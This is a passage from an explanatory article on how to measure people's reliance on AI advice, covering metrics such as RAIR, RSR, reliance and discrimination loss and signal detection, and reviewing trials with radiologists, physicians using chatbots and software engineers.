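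Final accuracy has a similar weakness. In another of Schoeffer and colleagues' examples, two kinds of explanation both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One makes people more selective, so they follow 30% of recommendations instead of 50%. The other makes them follow 90%, and the few recommendations they still reject are all correct. An experiment that reported only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

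The *switching rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It counts only changes of mind, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The doctor switched in 15 of 30 disagreements, a rate of 50%. Depending on which 15, she could have finished with 70 to 90 right answers.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person's estimate moved divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. If a surveyor values a house at £200,000, sees a program's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £275,000, the weight of advice is 0.75, whatever the house is really worth.

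Measures of agreement can hide differences in how AI affects decisions. Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on clinicians' decisions varied widely between studies. With MRI scans, the odds that a clinician would keep a wrong answer were about seven times the odds that they would correctly switch.

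Trust questionnaires are even further from behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though explanations had made people readier to accept right advice. Schemmer and colleagues also found that people with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, although both effects were small.

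### Right answers and first answers

Schemmer and colleagues knew the right answers, which RAIR and RSR require, because crowd workers had written the fake reviews. But people do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so the participants had little knowledge with which to judge the AI's advice. Their difficulty telling good advice from bad may reflect the task more than any general failing in how people use AI.

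Calculating these rates also requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which changes how they behave. Someone who has already judged a review is better prepared to question the AI, but may also be reluctant to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this reluctance could have lowered RAIR in their experiment. Answering first probably also makes over-reliance look rarer than it would be among people who see the AI's answer straight away. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no separate human stage before the AI is involved, and they designed their framework for such decisions.

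As an alternative, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answer from a model of how people answer the same questions unaided. This avoids the interruption, but an estimate can't establish what a particular lawyer or doctor would have concluded.

Another limitation is that the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven experiments used a simulated AI, and the tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and planning trips. Professionals have training, a reputation to protect and often a way to check the answer, all of which could change both rates.

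### Errors made common

The AI in the hotel-review experiment was right about 86% of reviews in general. At that rate, each participant would have seen about two wrong verdicts in 16, and would have judged perhaps one of those reviews correctly before seeing the AI's verdict. One case is too few to calculate a useful RSR, so Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half the verdicts were wrong.

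von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the same method in a study of *class imbalance*, which occurs when some categories are much rarer than others in an AI's training data. They asked 46 lay people to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI models, in random order. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other from data that consisted mostly of dengue cases. On the same test data, the balanced model was right 81.9% of the time and the unbalanced one 73.2%. Participants saw 60 cases from each, 30 with right advice and 30 with wrong advice.

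| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Mean RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Mean RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The same people had a RAIR more than four times as high with one model as with the other, though the task was the same and both models made the same number of errors. Von Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the pattern of the errors, and suggest that some people noticed the bias towards dengue and stopped listening to the AI even when it was right. A rate from one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people will treat a different tool, or even the same tool on a different mix of cases.

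The artificial mix of cases also conflicted with the instructions, which described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Dengue was about as common as the other diseases in the balanced set and far more common in the unbalanced set. A participant who took the instructions seriously had good reason to doubt advice that a patient had dengue, but whenever the fictitious patient did have it, that doubt would count as a mistake.

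The study also casts doubt on whether the first answer shows what people would think without AI. As participants worked through the cases with the unbalanced model, they chose dengue more and more often *before* seeing the advice, apparently because earlier advice had begun to shape their own judgment. If this influence leads someone to make the same error as the AI in their first answer, the case counts as agreement and is left out of both rates.

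People may also be better at catching errors when errors are common. *Rare-event labelling* is the task of finding occasional targets in a large set of images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. People also raised more false alarms as targets became more common.

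This test did not involve AI advice, but a tool's errors are also rare targets for the person checking its work. If the analogy holds, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong would make people look better at resisting wrong advice, and worse at accepting right advice, than they are at work. The effect may be weaker when participants get no feedback, as in the main part of the hotel-review experiment, because they have to guess how often the AI is wrong.

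### Open-ended text

These measures assume that the AI gives one answer to one question and that the person either accepts or rejects it. But chatbots mostly produce text, which people edit. Raees and Papangelis note that there is often no fixed right answer to compare such output with, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a memo, and the draft cites 12 cases, two of them invented. She removes one invented case but misses the other, keeps the ten real ones, and rewrites a paragraph she finds unclear. If each citation counts as one piece of advice, she handled 11 of 12 appropriately, or 92%. On the traditional count, she over-relied on one of the two invented citations, or 50%. If the whole memo counts as one piece of advice, her over-reliance is 100%, because she adopted a memo that still contained an invented case. The definitions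 don't determine which unit is correct. The paragraph she rewrote doesn't fit any of these counts, because it may have been neither right nor wrong.

RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated for the memo unless the lawyer first writes her own, which is the work she wanted the tool to do.

Errors of omission are harder to count. If the chatbot also left out the controlling case, a count of citations would not include that error, so she would still score 11 out of 12 whether or not she found the missing case.

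## How much to rely and when to rely: two sources of loss

The doctor in the X-ray example accepted eight of the tool's 15 wrong answers, yet she would have scored higher by following it every time. Guo and colleagues trace such conflicting verdicts to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which doesn't separate following a tool too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. Someone who follows a good tool too rarely may only need to learn how accurate it is, but someone who follows it in the wrong cases needs help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

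Guo and colleagues also object that counting cases treats all mistakes alike. If the doctor was much more likely than the tool to be right about an X-ray, following the tool was a serious mistake, but if they were about equally likely to be right, her choice hardly mattered. Following the tool counts as one case of over-reliance either way if the tool turns out to be wrong. They therefore measure reliance by how much it lowers the expected score. The score can be accuracy, but a hospital could also count a missed fracture as ten times worse than a false alarm.

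### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

In this framework, the final decision is a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer ($y^H$) and the AI's answer ($y^{AI}$). The *reliance level* is the switching rate expressed as a probability, where $a$ is the final decision:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^H]$$

Guo and colleagues compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who faces the same choices, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given the information available, and always picks the better bet. If every error were recognisable, the values for the doctor would be:

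| Quantity | Meaning | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | The better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it | 85% |
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | The best expected score from choosing case by case | 95% |
| Value of complementation, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ | The most that choosing case by case can add | 10 points |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$ | The best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did | 90% |
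| Behavioural performance, $B$ | The person's actual score | 84% |

The doctor and the tool disagreed on 30 X-rays, and the tool was right on 20 of them. A perfect chooser would follow the tool on those 20 and keep the doctor's answer on the other 10. That is a reliance level of 20/30, or 0.67, and the only errors left would be the five X-rays that both the doctor and the tool misread. The actual doctor followed the tool in 15 disagreements, so her reliance level was 0.50. She under-relied in the decision-theoretic sense, which compares her level with the rational one, even though she accepted most of the tool's wrong advice.

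To find out what this cost her, imagine a perfect chooser who has to follow the tool exactly 15 times. She would use all 15 on X-rays that the tool had read correctly and keep her own answer on the other 15, of which 10 would be right. That gives 90 right answers (65 + 15 + 10). The two losses are then:

$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} = \frac{95 - 90}{10} = 0.5$$

$$\text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta} = \frac{90 - 84}{10} = 0.6$$

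The discrimination loss comes from the three times the doctor switched to a wrong answer. Each time, she lost two right answers, the one she gave up and one she could have gained by switching on a different X-ray. The two losses add up to 1.1. A total of 1 would mean she did as well as if she had always followed the tool, so she did slightly worse.

### What a person can recognise

Nobody recognises every error. If the doctor could recognise none of the tool's errors, she would do best to follow the more accurate tool every time, as with Wang's machine. She would score 85% and accept all 15 of its wrong answers, which is the worst possible over-reliance by the traditional count.

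Most real situations lie in between. Suppose half of the disagreements involve patients with an old, healed fracture, which the tool often mistakes for a new one. On these 15 X-rays, the tool is right six times and the doctor nine times. On the other 15, the tool is right 14 times and the doctor once. A doctor who knew about this weakness, but had no other way to tell when the tool was wrong, would keep her own answer for old fractures and follow the tool otherwise, scoring 88% (65 + 9 + 14).

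| What the rational decision-maker can recognise | Appropriate reliance level | Benchmark | Best score at a level of 0.50 | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | 0.67 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 6 |
| Old fractures only | 0.50 | 88% | 88% | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 85% | 80% | 5 | −4 |

The doctor has a reliance level of 0.50 and a score of 84% in every row, but she relies too little in the first and last rows and exactly the right amount in the middle one. The negative figure in the last row means that she scored higher than someone who followed the tool at random half the time could expect to. Unless she was lucky, she could recognise something that this row leaves out.

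How well people can recognise an AI's mistakes also depends on the tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Two experiments reanalysed

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Alone, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.9% among people who saw the AI's verdicts, and to 74.6% among those who were also told that it was about 87% accurate. That was the best result in any condition, but 12 points below what people would have scored by accepting every verdict. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, Lai and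 Tan did not raise the AI's natural error rate.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance.

Guo and colleagues also compared the group that read about the AI's accuracy with a group that saw the most influential words highlighted. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that read the accuracy figure. They suggest that the figure helped people see when the AI was the better judge. This explanation is hard to accept because the same figure appeared with every review. Lai and Tan also found that people followed the AI more when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing, so participants may not have been using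 the number as information.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in similar earlier experiments the AI would have done better alone. They therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. In one task, participants answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 65% of these questions, and people alone had scored 67% in a pilot. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw written explanations.

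In every condition, people with AI help did better than either the AI or people working alone. On the LSAT questions, those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score did about 20% better than unassisted people. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain, because people then accepted the AI's answers more readily, right or wrong. That looks like over-reliance, and Bansal and colleagues interpreted it that way.

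Guo and colleagues found that the LSAT participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, and they gained only a small part of what choosing case by case could have added. The effect of following the AI too often may have been so small partly because the questions had four options, so the person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong, in which case following the AI did not change the result.

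### How solid the benchmark is

Both reanalyses depend on an estimate of what a rational decision-maker could have known. When every case is a different piece of text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they assume that the experiment's data match the true probabilities exactly. With only 20 LSAT questions, this means the rational decision-maker in effect knows every answer. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, and the rational decision-maker knows only how the AI and people perform in each group. They test the grouping on held-back data to avoid groups that fit only the cases used to create them.

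Guo and colleagues use the upper bound for their main results, though they report that the conclusions also hold with the lower one. But even the lower bound draws on results from the whole experiment, which no participant had, so the estimate partly reintroduces the hindsight they wanted to remove from the definition. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore reflect participants' failure to use information they could not have obtained.

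Dividing by $\Delta$ also makes the total loss very sensitive to small changes in the benchmark when a person has little to add. If the baseline is 87% and the benchmark 88%, a person who scores 75% has a total loss of 13, but with a benchmark of 89% the total would be 7. Where the gap is this small, percentage points are a safer measure.

A low discrimination loss also doesn't prove good judgment. If the doctor had followed the tool every time, her reliance loss would have been 1 and her discrimination loss 0, because someone who accepts every recommendation isn't choosing which ones to accept. A lawyer who never questions a chatbot would also have a discrimination loss of 0. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a high discrimination loss doesn't show whether the person misjudged the AI or herself.

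The framework requires people to form their own answer and also consider the AI's. In the hotel-review and LSAT experiments, the people who received AI help did not first answer on their own, so Guo and colleagues had to model those answers on how people generally answered the same questions. Asking people to answer first can affect the two losses differently. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start.

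Finally, the rational decision-maker can only choose between the two answers. A real doctor can order another X-ray and a lawyer can read the case, so either may do better than the benchmark, though checking can take time and money.

### Quantity and quality

Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction for people who see the AI's answer straight away. They measure the *quantity* of reliance by the agreement rate. The right quantity equals the AI's accuracy, because someone who made no mistakes would follow every right recommendation and no wrong ones. By this standard, the doctor relied the right amount, because her agreement rate was 85%.

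The verdict differs from Guo and colleagues' because the doctor and the tool both misread five X-rays. Schoeffer and colleagues' ideal doctor overrides the tool on these too and scores 100%. Guo and colleagues' ideal doctor has no right answer to choose for those five, so she agrees with the tool on 90 X-rays and scores 95%.

For someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, Schoeffer and colleagues derive the expected accuracy on yes-or-no questions:

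$$\text{Accuracy} = (1 - p) + (2p - 1)A$$

Here $p$ is the AI's accuracy and $A$ is the share of recommendations the person follows. If the AI is better than chance, the person's accuracy rises with every extra recommendation they follow, so they should follow them all. Even for a person with excellent judgment, too little reliance is more damaging than too much. If a tool is right 85% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 30 recommendations in 100 will do worse than the tool, because at most 15 of those overrides, fewer than half, can be right. Someone who overrides only five can do better.

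People can also beat a tool by luck. If a tool gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven at random, she has about an 18% chance of outscoring the tool. A small experiment can therefore show complementary performance by people who cannot tell when the tool is wrong.

The *quality* of reliance, $Q$, runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given quantity of reliance to 1 for the best. The doctor could have scored between 70% and 100% while agreeing with the tool on 85 X-rays, so her 84% gives a $Q$ of 14/30, or 0.47. Schoeffer and colleagues use $Q$ to compare experiments with different AI systems, but it depends on the tool's accuracy as well as the person's judgment. Someone who followed 85% of recommendations at random would have an expected $Q$ of 0.15 with this tool and 0.40 with a tool that is right 60% of the time.

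### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists have long separated a similar pair of failures in *signal detection theory*, which they use to study how people detect things such as a faint tone in noise. *Sensitivity* is how well a listener can tell when the tone is present, and *bias* is how readily she says that she heard it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI advice, building on *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). Right advice corresponds to the tone. A person forms an impression of how good each piece of advice is, and accepts the advice if the impression is favorable enough. Right advice usually makes a better impression than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems better than some right advice.

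The calculation needs only two rates from the disagreements. The hit rate ($HR$) is the share of right advice that the person accepts, which is the same as RAIR. The false alarm rate ($FAR$) is the share of wrong advice that she accepts, or 1 − RSR. For the doctor these are 0.60 and 0.30. The function $z$ converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR) = 0.25 - (-0.52) \approx 0.78$$

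$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(HR) + z(FAR)\right] \approx 0.14$$

A sensitivity ($d'$) of zero would mean she couldn't tell right advice from wrong at all, so 0.78 reflects some ability, but not much. A positive bias ($c$) means she leans towards rejecting advice.

That lean lowers her accuracy, because the tool is right in two disagreements out of three. If she kept the same sensitivity but accepted advice on weaker impressions, her best score under the model would be about 86%. She would accept about 18 of the 20 right answers and seven of the 10 wrong ones, and would then be more accurate than the tool. But her false alarm rate would more than double, so she would appear to be getting worse if judged only by how much wrong advice she accepted. To score much above 86%, she would have to become better at recognising errors.

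Berger and colleagues examined ten data sets covering more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The same formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so these people were less discerning than the doctor and more reluctant to change their minds. They ended up right in roughly 52% of disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and for four data sets Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing them with a separate group that received none.

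Signal detection theory can also describe the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. AI recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or sensitivity, but people needed less evidence before saying the theme was there. In a hospital, a shift like that could lead doctors to treat more healthy patients and miss fewer sick ones, with no change in overall accuracy. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but the experts in their study were members of the public who knew more about the puzzles.

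If people are poor at judging advice, one option is to have them answer without it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer separately, and that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides whenever they disagree. When they simulated this with the existing answers, it was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person rejected the AI's errors less often, 47% of the time compared with 80% for people who received advice. But the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people who received advice, and the AI was right more often than not. The arrangement needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

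## What trials with working professionals found

Most experiments on reliance tested novices, and professionals might handle AI advice better. In trials with doctors, experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but doctors still accept a good deal of it. They also reject correct advice that would have improved their results.

### Two early results

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten supplied ratings were right, but 12 of the last 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

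The radiologists relied far too much on the suggestions, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain because they had a suggestion for every image, and there is no record of how well they would have done alone. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the images correctly unaided, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20.

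The wrong ratings were errors of commission. An eye-tracking study examined errors of omission, in which the AI fails to flag a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. They could see the whole image and could have found the cancers themselves, but the missing flag seems to have discouraged them from searching.

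A trial of a chatbot found the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model when it came out in 2023. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

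The physicians relied on GPT-4 too little by the performance definition, since it could have added far more than two points. But some may never have seen the answers that earned the model its high score, because they asked vague questions or asked about only part of a case. The scores alone don't show whether physicians asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

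*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a later trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o.

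Half of the doctors could see ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but designed so that trained doctors could identify them, according to the trial's entry on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

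*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reported the results. Three physicians marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

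These averages include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, 29 points below the other group. On that assumption, doctors still got most of those cases right, either because they noticed the error or because they never read the advice. But the drop is large given that they were free to ignore ChatGPT and had studied its weaknesses.

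The trial found evidence of over-reliance but couldn't test for under-reliance, because it had no group without ChatGPT. It also couldn't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested 72 AI-trained physicians with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It again put errors into three of six cases, this time in both groups, and found that accuracy cues beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

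A 2026 study by Kücking and colleagues, which did have a baseline, gave 223 health professionals a simulated diagnostic task. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that correct recommendations raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong ones reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less. For someone who was right half the time, ten times the odds would mean being right about 91% of the time. The professionals made good use of correct advice but over-relied on advice that was wrong.

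### A live aid in simulated consultations

Written cases give a doctor all the facts at once, but in a real consultation she has to decide what to ask. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tried to reproduce a real consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients, which a language model played from a script. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI aid listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked alone.

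The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the aid and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was also right more often with the aid, 57.0% compared with 47.8%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, as they could in a clinic, so the comparison favored the aid. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the aid.

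Even when the doctors worked alone, the aid generated suggestions in the background. Cusacovich and colleagues could therefore count how often doctors agreed with suggestions that they had never seen:

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Suggestions visible | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

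The doctors who could see the AI's suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 57% of the consultations in which it was wrong. Doctors who could not see them made the same mistake 40% of the time, apparently because the cases that misled the AI misled them too. The traditional method would count the full 57% as over-reliance, but at most about 17 percentage points seem to come from seeing the suggestions, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

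When doctors saw the AI's suggestions, their agreement with it rose by about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong, which suggests they were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They gained overall mainly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. They also under-relied on it at times, passing over a right suggestion in 16 of 89 consultations.

### Right advice refused

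Under-reliance was much more common among the 42 Chinese orthopaedic doctors in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), by Li, Ma and colleagues. Each doctor diagnosed 40 written cases of rare diseases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. The model's main diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40 cases.

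This produced 1,680 pairs of answers. The doctors were right both times in 808 pairs, went from wrong to right in 435, and stayed wrong in 437. Their average accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, but they would have scored 90% by copying the model every time. The model got four cases wrong, which could account for at most 168 of the pairs where the doctors stayed wrong. In at least 269 pairs, then, the doctors rejected a correct answer from the model.

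No doctor gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but the trial hardly tested their resistance to bad advice. A doctor could be misled in this way only on a case she had solved and the model had not, and there were at most four of those. The doctors also knew the suggestions might be wrong, and they gave both answers on the same day, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

Other specialists have rejected good advice too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis. Küper and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists, who followed correct advice more than wrong advice but mostly kept their own opinions.

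*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study, compares its participants, most of them nurses, with Küper's dermatologists. The pilot's participants behaved quite differently from the dermatologists, accepting half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported less trust in those than in the correct ones. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, while the nurses judged short primary-care cases, so either the people or the task could explain the difference.

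Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. That result would occur if physicians relied too little on the AI, but also if they were poor at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### What experience changes

In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a larger experiment by Xu and colleagues with similar results. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Experienced physicians were about as accurate as usual when the tool was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation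 against what they already know, but beginners may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

Even the experienced physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, as users of many real tools do.

Experience can make a doctor better at telling good advice from bad, or it can make her more confident in her own opinion and so more inclined to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. Either change would help her resist wrong advice, but only the first would also help her accept right advice.

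The evidence is mixed on whether experts benefit more than non-experts from right advice. In the rare-disease study, senior doctors corrected 148 of their 248 initial mistakes (60%) after seeing the model's suggestions, while less senior colleagues corrected 287 of 624 (46%). Neither group gave up any right answers. The senior doctors may have known enough to recognise a good suggestion. In the Barrett's study, however, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a right suggestion. Experts were also more likely to abandon a right diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. How this relates to reliance is unclear, because they abandoned the AI's answer as well as their own.

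In the primary-care simulation, the aid seemed to help weaker doctors most. Those who did worst without it gained 35 points, while those who did best gained nothing. The aid also seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 points in the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues judged difficulty by how unaided doctors had done on the same cases, with an average of only three attempts at each. If three doctors happen to miss a fairly easy diagnosis, the case looks hard, and the next doctor's success with the aid is wrongly credited to it. The reverse applies to cases that look easy. Part of the pattern is therefore probably due to chance, as Cusacovich and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling these results exploratory.

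Medical training may help less when doctors have to learn from results that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments for *Doctors vs. Algorithms* in which an AI's classification of patients was misleading. In the first, a treatment worked equally well in both groups of patients, and in the second it didn't work in either. Physicians could see the evidence but kept trusting the classification, and in the second experiment they didn't realise that the treatment was useless. A doctor who knows what a fracture looks like can reject a wrong reading on sight, but that kind of knowledge doesn't help when the only sign of error is a pattern across many patients.

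### Software engineers

Software engineers, unlike doctors, can often test an AI's output by running it. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries about how they use language models at work (*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, 2026). Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-generated code into a live product without human review, and a smaller group would do so only for non-critical tasks.

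The same people were much less cautious about where they looked for information. About half said they often or very often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they frequently relied on one instead of dealing with coworkers or attending meetings. Senior engineers were less likely than others to consult the model first. One participant, asked about a day without access, said they would "wait until the LLM was available again".

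De Souza Santos and colleagues see over-reliance in this habit of asking the model first, but think that most participants handled the code itself appropriately. They had only the engineers' own accounts, and did not examine any code or count the errors that got through review, so the survey is not evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance in individual cases. People may also overstate how carefully they check, particularly when they know that checking is the respectable answer. The habit still matters because an engineer might learn from documentation or colleagues that the model is wrong.

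### From trial to practice

How badly wrong advice affects a trial's overall results depends on how much of it there is:

| Trial | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Planted | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 (50%), in one group | Planted | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 (36%) | The tool's own | Yes |
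| Li and colleagues | 4 of 40 (10%) | The model's own | Yes |

Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% accuracy with wrong suggestions on 30% of images ($0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20$). If the tool were wrong on only 5% and they responded the same way, they would average 77%. Trials with many AI errors may therefore exaggerate the total harm, even if people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

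Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have solved, so the wrong advice can mislead many doctors who would otherwise have been right. A tool's own errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for doctors too, as the 40% agreement with hidden suggestions shows. These natural errors may therefore mislead fewer such doctors, but a doctor reviewing the output is also less likely to notice them.

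Newer models have surpassed GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they make fewer diagnostic errors, as seems likely, doctors who ignore them as often as the doctors in Li's study did will give up more accuracy. The findings about wrong advice may stay relevant longer. Where researchers planted the errors, the results depend mainly on how doctors respond to plausible mistakes, which better models will still sometimes make.

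None of these trials put a patient at risk, and doctors might take more care when a mistake could hurt someone. Trials in real clinics have produced encouraging results, but they measured how patients fared, not whether doctors relied on the AI appropriately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the largest, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Professionals can evidently do better with a tool even when they are vulnerable to its errors, if it is right often enough.

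A single session also cannot show how skills change over time. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI for colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

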